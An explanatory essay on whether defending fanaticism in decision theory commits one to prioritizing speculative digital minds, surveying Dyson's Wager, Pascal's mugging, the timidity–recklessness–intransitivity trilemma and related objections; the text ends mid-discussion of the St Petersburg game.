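# Whether defending fanaticism commits one to prioritizing speculative digital minds

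## What are fanaticism and speculative digital minds?

Fanaticism, in decision theory and moral philosophy, is the claim that any chance of a large enough good, however tiny, is better than a modest good for certain. Many philosophers reject it. A few defend it, partly because rejecting it seems to require either timidity about small risks or an intransitive ranking of options, in which A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

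A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience. It might be an emulated human brain or an AI system of some other design. Computers could one day run far more minds than the Earth has people, so it seems that a defender of fanaticism would have to gamble on a small chance of creating or helping such minds. Whether this is true depends on exactly what fanaticism claims and what is uncertain about the minds.

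### Prospects and expected value

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses "prospect" for a situation in which outcomes can arise with different probabilities, which other authors call a "lottery". A donation to charity is a prospect, since the donor rarely knows what the money will achieve.

The expected value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescue plan has a one in ten chance of saving 50 people and otherwise saves nobody. If each life saved counts as 1, the plan's expected value is (0.1 × 50) + (0.9 × 0) = 5. A rival plan that saves four people for certain has an expected value of 4. According to expected value theory, one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher, so the risky plan is better even though it will probably save nobody.

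By the same calculation, if the risky plan had a one-in-a-million chance of working, it would have to save more than four million people to have the higher expected value. The chance can be as small as one likes, provided that the number of people saved can be large enough to make up for it.

Whether an outcome can be good enough to make up for any odds depends on what makes outcomes valuable. Totalism is the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value of all the lives in it, with no upper limit. For a totalist, adding enough good lives will therefore make up for any odds. Other theories of value lead to similar conclusions about different outcomes. An averagist, who cares about average rather than total wellbeing, would not accept long odds just for a larger population, but might for a population that contained one extremely long and blissful life.

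### The exact claim

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives the definition that most of the later debate uses. Slightly reworded, it runs:

> For every probability ε above zero and every finite value v, there is a finite value V such that an ε probability of V, and value 0 otherwise, is better than v for certain.

Fanaticism says that for any probability above zero, however small, and any modest value, some finite prize is large enough that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest value for certain. The size of the prize can depend on both the probability and the modest value. The claim that a single finite prize beats the modest value at every such probability is much stronger, and expected value theory does not support it. For example, the theory ranks saving one life for certain above a less than one in a trillion chance of saving a trillion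 lives. A defender of fanaticism can therefore consistently reject a particular long shot because its prize is too small for the odds.

Fanaticism also does not specify how much larger a prize must be to make up for a lower probability of winning it. Someone could demand prizes a million times larger than those at which the expected values balance and still be a fanatic, as long as some finite prize would be enough. This is why Wilkinson describes fanaticism as far weaker than expected value theory and thinks it is easier to defend.

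The claim is strong in another respect, because it depends only on the differences in value between outcomes. The value 0 in the definition marks the lower end of a comparison and need not represent an empty or worthless world. Fanaticism therefore applies even if every outcome contains billions of happy lives or a great deal of suffering.

Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same claim "recklessness", and state it for one type of good measured from one baseline. They avoid "fanaticism" because philosophers have used that word for several distinct ideas. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) includes losses in his statement of the view, adding that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of extreme disaster is even worse. This also bears on digital minds, since their lives might be miserable.

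### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson opens his defence with a case he calls Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor with $2,000 to give is choosing between two charities.

The first distributes bednets in low-income countries where malaria is endemic. The donor is certain that another $2,000 would allow it to prevent one more death. This certainty is a simplification, but the sum is realistic enough. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of one young child for every $3,710 it receives, and produces health benefits of roughly equal worth for every $1,690.

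The second charity does speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be ubiquitous in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, our distant descendants may be able to use positronium to carry out all the operations of human minds living blissful lives, and so sustain valuable life indefinitely. There is a tiny probability that the donation will lead the researchers to a stable method they would not otherwise have found, and that someone will eventually use that method to create infinitely many blissful lives.

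The physics behind the wager comes from Dyson, who argued in 1979 that, in a suitable universe, a computation could run forever on a finite supply of energy if it hibernated from time to time. Wilkinson notes that Anders Sandberg, who has studied such proposals, thinks our universe is probably not suitable. However, the wager requires only a probability above zero that it is.

Given totalism, expected value theory favours funding the research even if the odds of success are 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> and the donor will almost certainly have let someone die for nothing. Wilkinson admits that he finds this conclusion counterintuitive, but he accepts it. The payoff can be finite. At those odds, more than 10<sup>100</sup> blissful lives would be enough, if each counted for as much as the life saved from malaria.

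Fanaticism concerns finite values, so reaching the verdict on the infinite prize without expected value theory requires one more principle, stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one prospect is at least as good as another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and it is better if some of those chances are higher. Fanaticism implies that there is a finite prize V such that a tiny chance of V is better than one life for certain. Replacing V with infinitely many blissful lives at the same probability improves the prospect, so by transitivity the new prospect is also better than the certain life.

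Philosophers usually discuss Dyson's Wager as a puzzle about small probabilities, but it also involves digital minds. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, defines a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, including brain simulations. The blissful lives in the wager fit that definition if they involve experience, and it is hard to see how they could be blissful without it.

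Wilkinson assumes that lives of that kind, "if properly implemented", would be worth as much as ours, and he cites the philosopher David Chalmers for arguments. He adds in his third footnote that the example does not depend on this assumption. It is enough that such lives might, for all the donor knows, have similar value. Suppose the donor thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that positronium lives would matter as human lives do. The probability of the valuable outcome then falls from 10<sup>-100</sup> to 10<sup>-103</sup>. The example still works if the prize is infinite, or if it is finite but a thousand times larger than before.

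The definition of fanaticism does not involve minds of any kind. Positronium computation provides the enormous value the wager requires, but any other source of that much value would serve the argument equally well.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Dyson's Wager is easily confused with two older cases. One is Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for belief in God, in which the prize is infinite happiness for the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains that if p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has an expected value of p × ∞ plus some finite amount, which is infinite, while wagering against God has a finite expected value. This holds for any p above zero, so a single prize beats every certain finite good at every probability above zero, which no finite prize could do on expected value theory. Beckstead and Thomas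 give this attitude to infinite payoffs a separate name, "infinity obsession", though they argue that reckless theories lead to it.

The original version of Dyson's Wager has an infinite prize, so it shares the difficulties that infinity raises for Pascal's Wager, but the finite version avoids them. Pascal's gambler stands to gain his own salvation, whereas Wilkinson spreads the value over many lives, because one might think that a single life can add only so much to the value of the world.

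Pascal's mugging doesn't require infinite value. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presents it as a dialogue and credits the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. A mugger tells Pascal that he has magical powers and offers a reward in exchange for Pascal's wallet. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, and values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. That offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet. The mugger follows the order of the definition, naming the prize only after the probability and the value of the wallet are set.

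That tactic also separates the mugging from Dyson's Wager, where nobody adjusts the prize to suit the donor's doubts. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld contrasts the muggers with future philanthropists who must choose between nets that ward off fevers and an attempt to build "magical machines" that might benefit far more people. No one is exploiting the philanthropists. They are making the best estimates they can, but people are bad at estimating very small probabilities.

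The distinction affects which replies are available. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* describes an earlier version of the mugging in which the mugger threatens to simulate people and torture them, so the victims are digital minds. The post's answer is to commit in advance to ignoring blackmail. This may work against a mugger, but it doesn't help the donor in Dyson's Wager, whom nobody is threatening. One also can't always object that the story is far-fetched, because *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magical powers with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic, if tiny, chances that everyday actions affect it.

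### Three uncertainties about digital minds

"Speculative digital minds" are those whose existence, moral standing or dependence on our action is very improbable or very uncertain. These doubts are easy to confuse, because each lowers confidence that a given act will do any good. Digital minds in general need not be improbable. Only 12% of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought it less than 50% likely that someone will eventually create them, although Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably over-represents people who take the subject seriously.

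One doubt is whether a digital mind would be a moral patient, which Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* as a being that matters morally for its own sake. Being a digital mind, in the sense of having experiences, does not by definition make a system a moral patient. Many philosophers think that consciousness is enough, but *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review, points out that others deny this and that the debate is far from settled. One may also doubt whether an actual machine is conscious.

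Whether any such systems will exist is a separate question from how many there will be. A single AI system that matters morally might deserve careful treatment, but it would not outweigh humanity on numbers. In a toy calculation, Long and colleagues assign a probability of 25% to each of three claims: that any sentient being is a moral patient, that running the right computations is enough to make a system sentient, and that AI systems able to run them will exist soon. If the claims are independent, there is about a 2% chance that some AI moral patients will exist by that route, whether a dozen or a trillion.

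The remaining doubt is whether anyone's choice will make a difference to digital minds. If the lives of a trillion digital minds will go the same way whatever the donor does, she has no reason to spend the $2,000 on them. Wilkinson assumes influence in his case by stipulating that the research might succeed if she donates and will not succeed otherwise. Real donors have to estimate the probability that their donation will make a difference, and it may be by far the smallest number in the calculation. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, likewise distinguishes numbers from influence when he writes that our duties will grow with the number and variety of possibly sentient beings and with our impacts on them.

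Small probabilities can differ greatly from one another, and acting on a 1% or 2% risk does not require fanaticism. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that even a 1% chance that whole-brain emulations have moral interests makes the expected harm of mistreating them enormous. That argument concerns beings we would affect directly but whose moral status is uncertain, and 1% is far higher than the odds in Dyson's Wager. Long and colleagues similarly think their 2% figure is too high to ignore, though they allow that one could debate whether to ignore a chance of one in a hundred million.

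A donor can doubt the moral status of digital minds in two ways. She may be unsure whether positronium computation would produce any experience. This is uncertainty about which outcome would occur, and Wilkinson's footnote deals with it directly. Or she may be sure that the experience would exist but unsure whether experience in a computer has moral weight, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) uses "fanaticism" for a problem of this second kind. It gives the example of a robot that weights each moral theory's verdict by its credence in that theory. A theory in which the robot has very little credence determines what it does, because the stakes are so high according to that theory. Wilkinson's definition does not cover that case, because he takes totalism as given and attaches probabilities to outcomes. A donor who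 doubts the moral theory itself therefore also needs a rule for acting on theories she thinks are probably false.

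## Why does rejecting fanaticism force timidity or intransitivity?

People usually reject fanaticism because its implications about long shots look absurd. Beckstead and Thomas show the drawbacks of rejecting it by describing a series of trades, each of which looks like an obvious improvement.

### The devil's deals

A woman on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten happy years with probability 0.999. If it fails, she dies at once. She accepts, and he offers her 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.998. Deal n gives her 10<sup>n</sup> happy years with probability 0.999<sup>n</sup>. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so her expected happy years rise by a factor of 9.99.

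An hour later she has made 50,000 trades. Her ticket is good for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than a 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> chance of working, and she dies that night. Each trade seemed better than keeping the ticket she had, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first.

She may have had reason to stop, since extra years may matter less to a person who already has a great many. *Summary*, Francis's short account of the paper, allows that refusing a trade may not be so bad when only one's own lifespan is at stake. It therefore changes the prize to lives saved. Deal 0 now saves one person for certain, and each later deal saves ten times as many people with a slightly lower probability. Stopping is harder to justify here, since the ten-thousandth person saved has as much to lose as the first.

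After n trades, the chance of success is 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which falls below one in a billion once n is greater than ln(10<sup>-9</sup>) / ln(0.999), or about 20,712.9. So after 20,713 trades, someone who accepts every offer has given up a certain rescue for a less than one in a billion chance of saving 10<sup>20,713</sup> people. Reaching the odds in Dyson's Wager, 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, takes about 230,000 trades. Smaller steps make the sequence longer. Wilkinson lowers the probability by one part in a million at each step, so his version takes about 20.7 million steps to pass one in a billion.

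### The trilemma and its proof

The particular numbers don't matter. Beckstead and Thomas need only a "standard of closeness", a rule for when a drop from one probability to another counts as slight. One such rule counts every drop of 0.1% or less as slight. Beckstead and Thomas then define three properties a theory might have. If the agent doesn't receive a payoff, they get only the baseline.

- A theory is timid if, however strictly we define a slight drop, there are a finite payoff x and a slight drop from probability p to q such that x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff with probability q.
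- A theory is reckless if it is fanatical about the payoff in question, so that for any finite x and any p above zero, some finite y with probability p is better than x for certain.
- A theory is non-transitive if it violates transitivity for at least one trio of prospects.

Every theory is at least one of timid, reckless and intransitive. To see why, take any theory that is transitive and not timid. Because it is not timid, there is some standard of closeness on which a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Start with a payoff x for certain and pick any target probability p, however small. Go from 1 down to p through a finite list of probabilities, 1 > p<sub>1</sub> > p<sub>2</sub> > … > p<sub>n</sub> = p, each close to the one before by that standard. Some payoff x<sub>1</sub> with probability p<sub>1</sub> is better than x for certain,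 some payoff x<sub>2</sub> with probability p<sub>2</sub> is better than x<sub>1</sub> with probability p<sub>1</sub>, and so on down to some payoff x<sub>n</sub> with probability p. By transitivity, x<sub>n</sub> with probability p is better than x for certain. This holds for any x and p, so the theory is reckless.

The proof depends on the list being finite. If the drops shrank quickly enough, the probabilities could approach some level, such as one half, without ever passing it. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* discusses a similar objection by Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve, who compared an older argument of the same form to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. Beckstead and Thomas avoid the problem by requiring that every probability have a margin around it within which all other probabilities count as close to it. Anything just above one half is then close to one half,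 so one slight drop reaches one half and another goes below it.

A person can be timid about one good and reckless about another. For example, she might be timid about the length of her own life but reckless about the number of people she saves. So if she thinks it good to create happy digital minds, but would refuse every long shot at creating them, however many minds it might create, she has to be timid about that good or give up transitivity. The same choice arises for bad outcomes. A negatively reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of vastly more. A negatively timid person sometimes refuses to reduce the amount of suffering enormously if doing so makes suffering slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas think their case against timidity is, if anything, stronger for bad outcomes.

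### Minimal Trade-Offs

Wilkinson, who credits the argument to Beckstead, states the assumption behind the sequence as a principle he calls Minimal Trade-Offs. According to this principle, there is a fixed fraction r below 1 such that, for every value v and probability p, some multiple r* is large enough to make a value of r* × v with probability r × p better than v with probability p. The fraction can be as close to 1 as one likes. In effect, the principle denies timidity, with the closeness of the probabilities measured as a ratio.

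Applying the principle n times multiplies the original probability by r<sup>n</sup>, which eventually falls below any ε above zero. By transitivity, a modest good that is sure to occur is worse than some enormous good with probability below ε. By stochastic dominance, raising that probability to ε can only improve the prospect, so fanaticism follows.

The principle is somewhat less minimal than its name suggests, because the same r has to work for every prospect. A weaker principle would require only that every prospect be worse than some less probable one with a bigger prize. This does not lead to fanaticism, since the successive probabilities could be 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, never falling below one half. Someone who thinks the value of payoffs has an upper limit that none can reach could accept the weaker principle. She would always trade a little probability for a bigger prize, but she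 would give up less and less as the value of the prize approached the limit.

Wilkinson concedes that denying Minimal Trade-Offs might seem more plausible than accepting fanaticism, and that denying it has no obvious drawback apart from the clash with intuition. He puts more weight on his arguments about scale independence and remote events in ancient Egypt than on this one. Beckstead and Thomas, however, do find other drawbacks, which depend partly on why one refuses the devil.

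### Reasons to refuse a trade

One could hold that extra years or lives can add only so much value. Under expected value theory, a view is timid about a good exactly when that good's value has an upper limit, and reckless exactly when it has none. Suppose the limit is 1,000 units and the woman's ticket offers a payoff worth 999 with probability p, so its expected value is 999p. The devil's next ticket works with probability 0.999p, so even if its payoff were at the limit, it would be worth only 0.999p × 1,000 = 999p. She accepts his early offers but refuses once the payoff is this close to the limit.

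Totalism has no such limit, and neither do many other views. Beckstead and Thomas point out that giving priority to the badly off, or caring about equality as well as wellbeing, does not by itself create one. They especially doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can get, since each further year of misery doesn't seem less bad than the last.

Someone who thinks value is unlimited might still appeal to risk aversion. Expected utility theory ranks prospects by their probability-weighted utility, and utility can grow more slowly than value, so a person can prefer saving ten people for certain to an even chance of saving nine or eleven, even though the expected number saved is the same. But ordinary risk aversion is not enough to stop the devil. Suppose the woman's utility rises by one unit each time her years increase tenfold. She would refuse after about 1,000 trades, because by then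 another factor of ten adds only 0.1% to the utility of the prize. The devil could then offer her 10<sup>2,000</sup> years instead of 10<sup>1,001</sup>, and she would accept. To refuse whatever he offers, she needs a utility function with an upper limit, which means extreme risk aversion about large payoffs.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's rival account of risk aversion adjusts the weight of probabilities as well as the utility of outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas show that it also leads to recklessness unless utility is bounded. For instance, a cautious person might square the probability of winning, so that a one in a billion chance counts as only 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>. She would still give up a certain good for that chance if the prize had more than 10<sup>18</sup> times the utility.

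A different strategy is to ignore very improbable outcomes. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli, but its simple form fails. If someone will gain a random length of extra life between zero and one year, each exact length has probability zero, and ignoring all of them leaves nothing to evaluate. The result can also depend on how finely one describes outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless specific ways, each with a probability below it.

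Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by discounting the tails of the distribution, a method they call tail discounting. One sets a threshold ε and calls a payoff extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below ε. One then compares prospects by their expected value given that the payoff is not extreme, using extreme payoffs only to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the woman would accept the devil's first 11,507 trades and refuse the next, because the probability would fall below the threshold.

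### The costs of timidity

Beckstead and Thomas use an example in which little is lost to answer a possible defense of timidity, that refusing a trade is not so strange because a slight drop in the chance of an enormous payoff is a serious loss. In the example, a mechanism will save 1,000 people if a particular raffle ticket wins, which has a probability of 0.1. A timid theory might rank this as no worse than a 0.099 chance of saving any number of people.

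Now suppose that engineers redesign the mechanism to save 10,000 people, but the new one fails one time in a hundred and then saves only 999. It has a 0.099 chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.001 chance of saving 999. The next design saves 100,000 people, or 998 if it fails. Each redesign saves one fewer person if it fails, but ten times as many in an event that is 99 times more likely. After 1,000 redesigns, the mechanism saves 10<sup>1,003</sup> people with probability 0.099 and nobody if it fails. If every redesign is an improvement, then by transitivity the last design is better than the original, contrary to the timid verdict. So the timid must hold that at least one redesign is not an improvement, which is much harder to believe than that the devil's offers eventually become too risky.

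Timidity can also make choices depend on events that nobody involved can affect. Suppose that, whatever we do, n lives will exist in a distant galaxy with probability p. We can create additional lives here in one of two ways, which Beckstead and Thomas label B and C.

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| We do nothing | n distant lives | none | none |
| We choose B | n distant lives | n lives here | none |
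| We choose C | n distant lives and N lives here | none | none |

Let p be more than a trillion times q, and N a trillion times n. If we count only the lives we can affect, C gives a trillion times as many lives as B with over a trillion times the probability, so it seems obviously better. But if we count every life, B gives n lives with probability p + q, and C gives n + N lives with the slightly lower probability p. Timidity implies that in some case of this kind C is not better than B, because no increase in the payoff makes up for the slightly lower probability. In Francis's version, where the payoff is lives saved, whether C is better according to timidity depends on whether someone in the other galaxy has decided to attempt a rescue. Without that attempt, there are no distant lives to count and C is clearly better.

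One might respond by counting only the lives that one's choice affects. Beckstead and Thomas cite other work on the problems with this reply. They add that the distance of the unaffected lives only makes the case more vivid, since it would also be odd for unaffected lives nearby to matter so much.

Timid theories also tend to recommend extreme caution even when no probabilities are tiny. Suppose that 10<sup>10</sup> years of happy life would bring someone very close to the upper limit of value or utility. She can choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives her 10<sup>10</sup> happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives her 10<sup>80</sup> happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. On a timid theory, she should take the first bet, because the extra happy years add too little value to justify risking one more second of misery.

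Tail discounting gives sensible results for the coin, because neither outcome is improbable enough to ignore. It has a worse problem near its threshold, ε. A prospect of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives with a probability just below ε is no better than one of creating a single life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

These theories don't avoid long shots altogether, either. A tail discounter with a threshold of 0.00001 would still give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of a big enough prize, and in the example above the woman ends up with a chance of about 1 in 100,000 of surviving the night. Bounded theories lead to stranger long shots. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory on which past generations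 suffered terribly and someone falsified the records. They can choose either a modest benefit for everyone alive if the records are true, or a benefit for only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. The first option adds almost nothing, because a world with such a happy past is already near the upper limit of value. Even a small benefit counts for much more if the past was terrible, so a bounded theory can favor betting on the conspiracy theory.

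The raffle and distant galaxy examples raise problems for every timid theory. The coin and utopia examples raise problems for the particular theories that Beckstead and Thomas examine. Beckstead and Thomas allow that some other timid theory might avoid these latter problems, though they don't see how.

### Giving up transitivity

Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, but they think it would be fair to become more confident in rejecting it after seeing their objections to the alternatives. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued at length that transitivity is open to doubt, using sequences that resemble the devil's deals.

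Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, reports asking thousands of people in lecture audiences two questions. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. By his informal estimate, over 95% prefer the shorter, slightly worse pain. The second is whether it would be better to live a very long life with two years of excruciating torture and fifteen mosquito bites a month, or an equally long one with no torture and sixteen bites a month. He estimates that over 95% prefer the life with the extra bite. Yet a series of steps, each making the pain slightly milder but much longer, leads from the torture to the extra bite. If each step makes things worse, then by transitivity the life with the torture is better than the life with the extra bite, which almost nobody believes.

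Such arguments may look like the puzzle about baldness, in which removing one hair at a time seems never to make a man bald. In *Rethinking the Good*, a review of the book on which Temkin's article draws, Kraut thinks Temkin answers this charge. The baldness puzzle gives us reason to deny that one hair can never make a difference, but not to deny that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts far longer.

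One could instead look for a sharp break somewhere between torture and discomfort. Such a break is less plausible in the devil's deals, because they vary the probability of a good rather than the intensity of a pain. Beckstead and Thomas observe that probability has a well-established numerical scale with no natural line between high and low.

"Better than" could fail to be transitive if how good an outcome is can depend on what one compares it with. Temkin calls this picture "essentially comparative" and contrasts it with one on which the goodness of a thing depends only on the thing itself, so that degrees of goodness are like heights and transitivity follows. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, identifies the comparative picture as one of the two core claims of Temkin's book. Kraut illustrates it with three baseball teams. Team A always beats B through better pitching, B always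 beats C through better batting, and C always beats A through better strategy. A different standard decides each match, so the circular ranking involves no contradiction. One could try to explain the devil's deals in the same way, by saying that the size of the prize matters most when comparing neighbouring deals and its security matters most when comparing the last deal with the first.

Wilkinson replies that the best arguments against transitivity assume several kinds of moral value, whereas he considers theories with only one. This reply has some force for the version about saving lives, where only the number of people who live is at stake. But it may not persuade someone who thinks that size and security are separate grounds for ranking prospects.

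Other critics attack the sequences themselves. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, constructs versions that mix good and bad experiences. He argues that opponents of transitivity would have to rank something good below something that is not good, which he thinks is impossible. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that some steps in such sequences are merely "almost better", and that this relation, unlike "better", can be cyclic. If this were also true of the devil's deals, and no prize could make some slight drop in probability fully better, the result would be a form of timidity. It would explain why each trade is tempting but would not avoid the drawbacks of refusing one.

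The standard objection to intransitive rankings is the money pump. Suppose the woman thinks that each of the devil's tickets is better than the one before, but that the original ticket is better than the last. After 50,000 trades, she would pay him a small fee to get her original ticket back. She could then repeat the whole process, losing money each time. The pump works only if her preferences form a full circle. If she thought only that the last ticket was not better than the first, she would have no reason to pay to go back.

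She might reply that she would foresee the money pump and decline the first trade. That saves her money, but she has to refuse a trade she thinks is an improvement. She might instead deny that she must choose according to her rankings. Kraut stresses that Temkin's principles compare states of affairs and are not rules for action, so she could believe in a circular ranking and still follow a policy of never paying to get back to where she started. She would then need some other account of how to choose.

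The need is more pressing when there is no sequence of trades. Temkin notes that we often narrow options in pairs, for example by test-driving two cars and discarding the worse one, and that this makes sense only if "better than" is transitive. If the devil laid out all 50,001 tickets at once, the woman would find each one worse than some other ticket.

Temkin no longer claims that transitivity fails. He now thinks that transitivity and the judgments behind his sequences can't all be true, and he compares himself to a juggler who has to drop one of several valuable balls but can't decide which.

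## What further arguments support fanaticism, and what does accepting it cost?

A person can reject fanaticism by refusing one of the devil's trades and accepting that the refusal looks odd. Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism also causes problems for how she ranks options when the stakes grow, and when she is unsure about events her choice can't affect.

### Scale independence

According to scale independence, multiplying every value in two prospects by the same positive number never changes which prospect is better. So if a 90% chance of saving two people is better than saving one for certain, then a 90% chance of saving 2,000 is better than saving 1,000 for certain.

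The principle is plausible for moral value because moral value is not a means to something else, and under totalism the thousandth life adds as much as the first. It would be wrong for money, since a person's thousandth dollar may do her less good than her first. Wilkinson also argues that totalism determines how differences in value compare but gives no natural unit, so one can write the values of two outcomes as 1 and 2 or as 1,000 and 2,000. A rule for ranking prospects that treated these two versions differently would depend on facts about value that totalism doesn't contain.

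If fanaticism is false, then for some tiny probability ε and some modest good, such as saving ten lives for certain, no prize with probability ε is better than the modest good, however large the prize. It also matters whether any prize with probability ε is better than a smaller certain good.

If an ε chance of saving V people is better than saving one for certain, scale independence implies that an ε chance of saving 10V people is better than saving ten for certain. But we assumed that no prize could make an ε chance better than saving ten for certain, so we would have to reject scale independence. Theories with bounded utility do reject it. Suppose that a person's utility from saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000), which approaches 1 without reaching it. She prefers a 50% chance of saving 30 people to saving ten for certain, because its expected utility is 0.0146 rather than 0.0099. If both numbers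 of lives are 100 times larger, she prefers saving 1,000 for certain, with a utility of 0.5, to a 50% chance of saving 3,000, with an expected utility of 0.375.

The alternative is that no prize with probability ε is better than even the smallest certain good. A chain of trades from certainty down to ε, like the devil's deals, must then break at some pair of neighbouring probabilities. Given scale independence, no prize at the lower probability is better than even the smallest good at the higher one. Rules that ignore all probabilities below a fixed threshold, such as tail discounting, break in this way at the threshold. We rarely know probabilities that precisely, so such a rule would often leave us unable to tell which option is better.

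One might object that fanatics are just as sensitive, because they treat a tiny chance of a huge prize very differently from no chance. Wilkinson replies that zero and a positive probability differ in kind, while two neighbouring positive probabilities differ only in degree.

The dilemma is a bigger problem for thresholds than for bounded utility. Someone who thinks utility has an upper limit already believes that extra lives count for less near the limit, and scale dependence follows from that belief. But she has to say where the limit is, and totalism gives her no reason to put it in one place rather than another.

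### Ancient Egypt

In population ethics, the Egyptology objection is a standard complaint against averagism. If we should create a new person only when doing so raises the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, the decision can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson makes a similar complaint about risk.

This objection is easiest to make against theories that violate background independence, the principle that adding the same known value to every outcome leaves the ranking of prospects unchanged. Suppose the person above uses the utility function n/(n + 1,000), where n is the total number of good lives in history. If there were no other good lives, she would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a 50% chance of saving 3,000. If ancient Egypt contained 100,000 good lives, she would prefer the gamble.

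A theory can satisfy background independence and still reject fanaticism, but its rankings will then depend on how uncertain we are about Egypt. Suppose the safe option saves one life for certain, so v = 1, and the risky option has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion people. Suppose also that the theory ranks no prize at those odds above the one certain life.

A totalist cares about the total value of the world, including its past, so she has to add her uncertainty about Egypt to both options. Suppose this uncertainty has a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails. Its scale is the distance from the centre within which half of the probability lies. Wilkinson's argument works if the scale is at least v/ε, which here is one billion lives, and the prize is large enough.

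Choose any level u of total value. The safe option makes a difference to reaching u only if Egypt's value, B, falls short by no more than one life. The risky option makes a difference only if the gamble succeeds and B falls short by no more than ten billion lives. So the risky option gives at least as high a chance of reaching u whenever

> ε × P(u − V ≤ B < u) ≥ P(u − v ≤ B < u).

A curve with a scale of one billion is so flat that the chance of B landing in any particular interval one life wide is at most 1/(π × 10<sup>9</sup>), or about 3.2 in ten billion. The safe option can therefore raise the chance of reaching u by no more than that. If u is at the centre of the curve, the chance that B falls short of it by no more than ten billion is about 0.47. Multiplying this by the one-in-a-billion chance that the risky option succeeds gives 4.7 in ten billion, so the risky option helps more.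 The same is true for every other value of u. By stochastic dominance, the risky option is better once we include the uncertainty about Egypt.

So someone who rejects fanaticism must say that the gamble is not better if she knows what happened in Egypt, but is better if she is uncertain enough about it, even though nothing she does can change what happened there.

A scale of one billion lives means an even chance that Egypt's value is more than a billion lives away from one's best guess, and nobody is that uncertain about Egypt. Wilkinson grants that what we know about Egypt may rule out such distributions, but the uncertainty could concern anything our choices don't affect. He cites an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that we should be this uncertain about the number of inhabited planets, and hence about the value of distant parts of the universe. If Tarsney is right, stochastic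 dominance alone favours many gambles at odds of one in a billion, and probably some at much longer odds, so rejecting fanaticism would do little to avoid them.

### The Indus Valley

We know even less about the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley than about Egypt, but archaeologists could learn more. Suppose B now represents our uncertainty about the Indus Valley, and years of research would reveal B's exact value.

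Someone who rejects fanaticism but accepts background independence knows that, after the research, she would judge the risky option no better than the safe one, because whatever the value turned out to be, it would be the same for both. Yet until she does the research, stochastic dominance requires her to rank the risky option as better, so she can't adopt the judgment she knows she would reach. Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection and considers it worse than anything fanaticism implies.

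Russell identifies the principle behind the objection as negative reflection. If one prospect is not better than another whatever the answer to a question, then it is not better before we know the answer. The principle is attractive, but fanatics have to reject it too.

### A gamble better than any of its prizes

The obvious objection to fanaticism is that its verdicts seem absurd. Wilkinson gives this little weight because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are good reasons to distrust the feeling that a 1% risk is nothing, but they are weaker evidence that our intuitions are wrong about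 odds of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, where even someone who has thought carefully about the numbers may want to refuse the gamble.

The St Petersburg game raises another problem for fanaticism, one that does not depend on intuitions about particular long shots. In this game, one flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on flip n, the prize is 2<sup>n</sup> happy lives. Each possible prize contributes 2<sup>−n</sup> × 2<sup>n</sup> = 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, even though every prize is finite.

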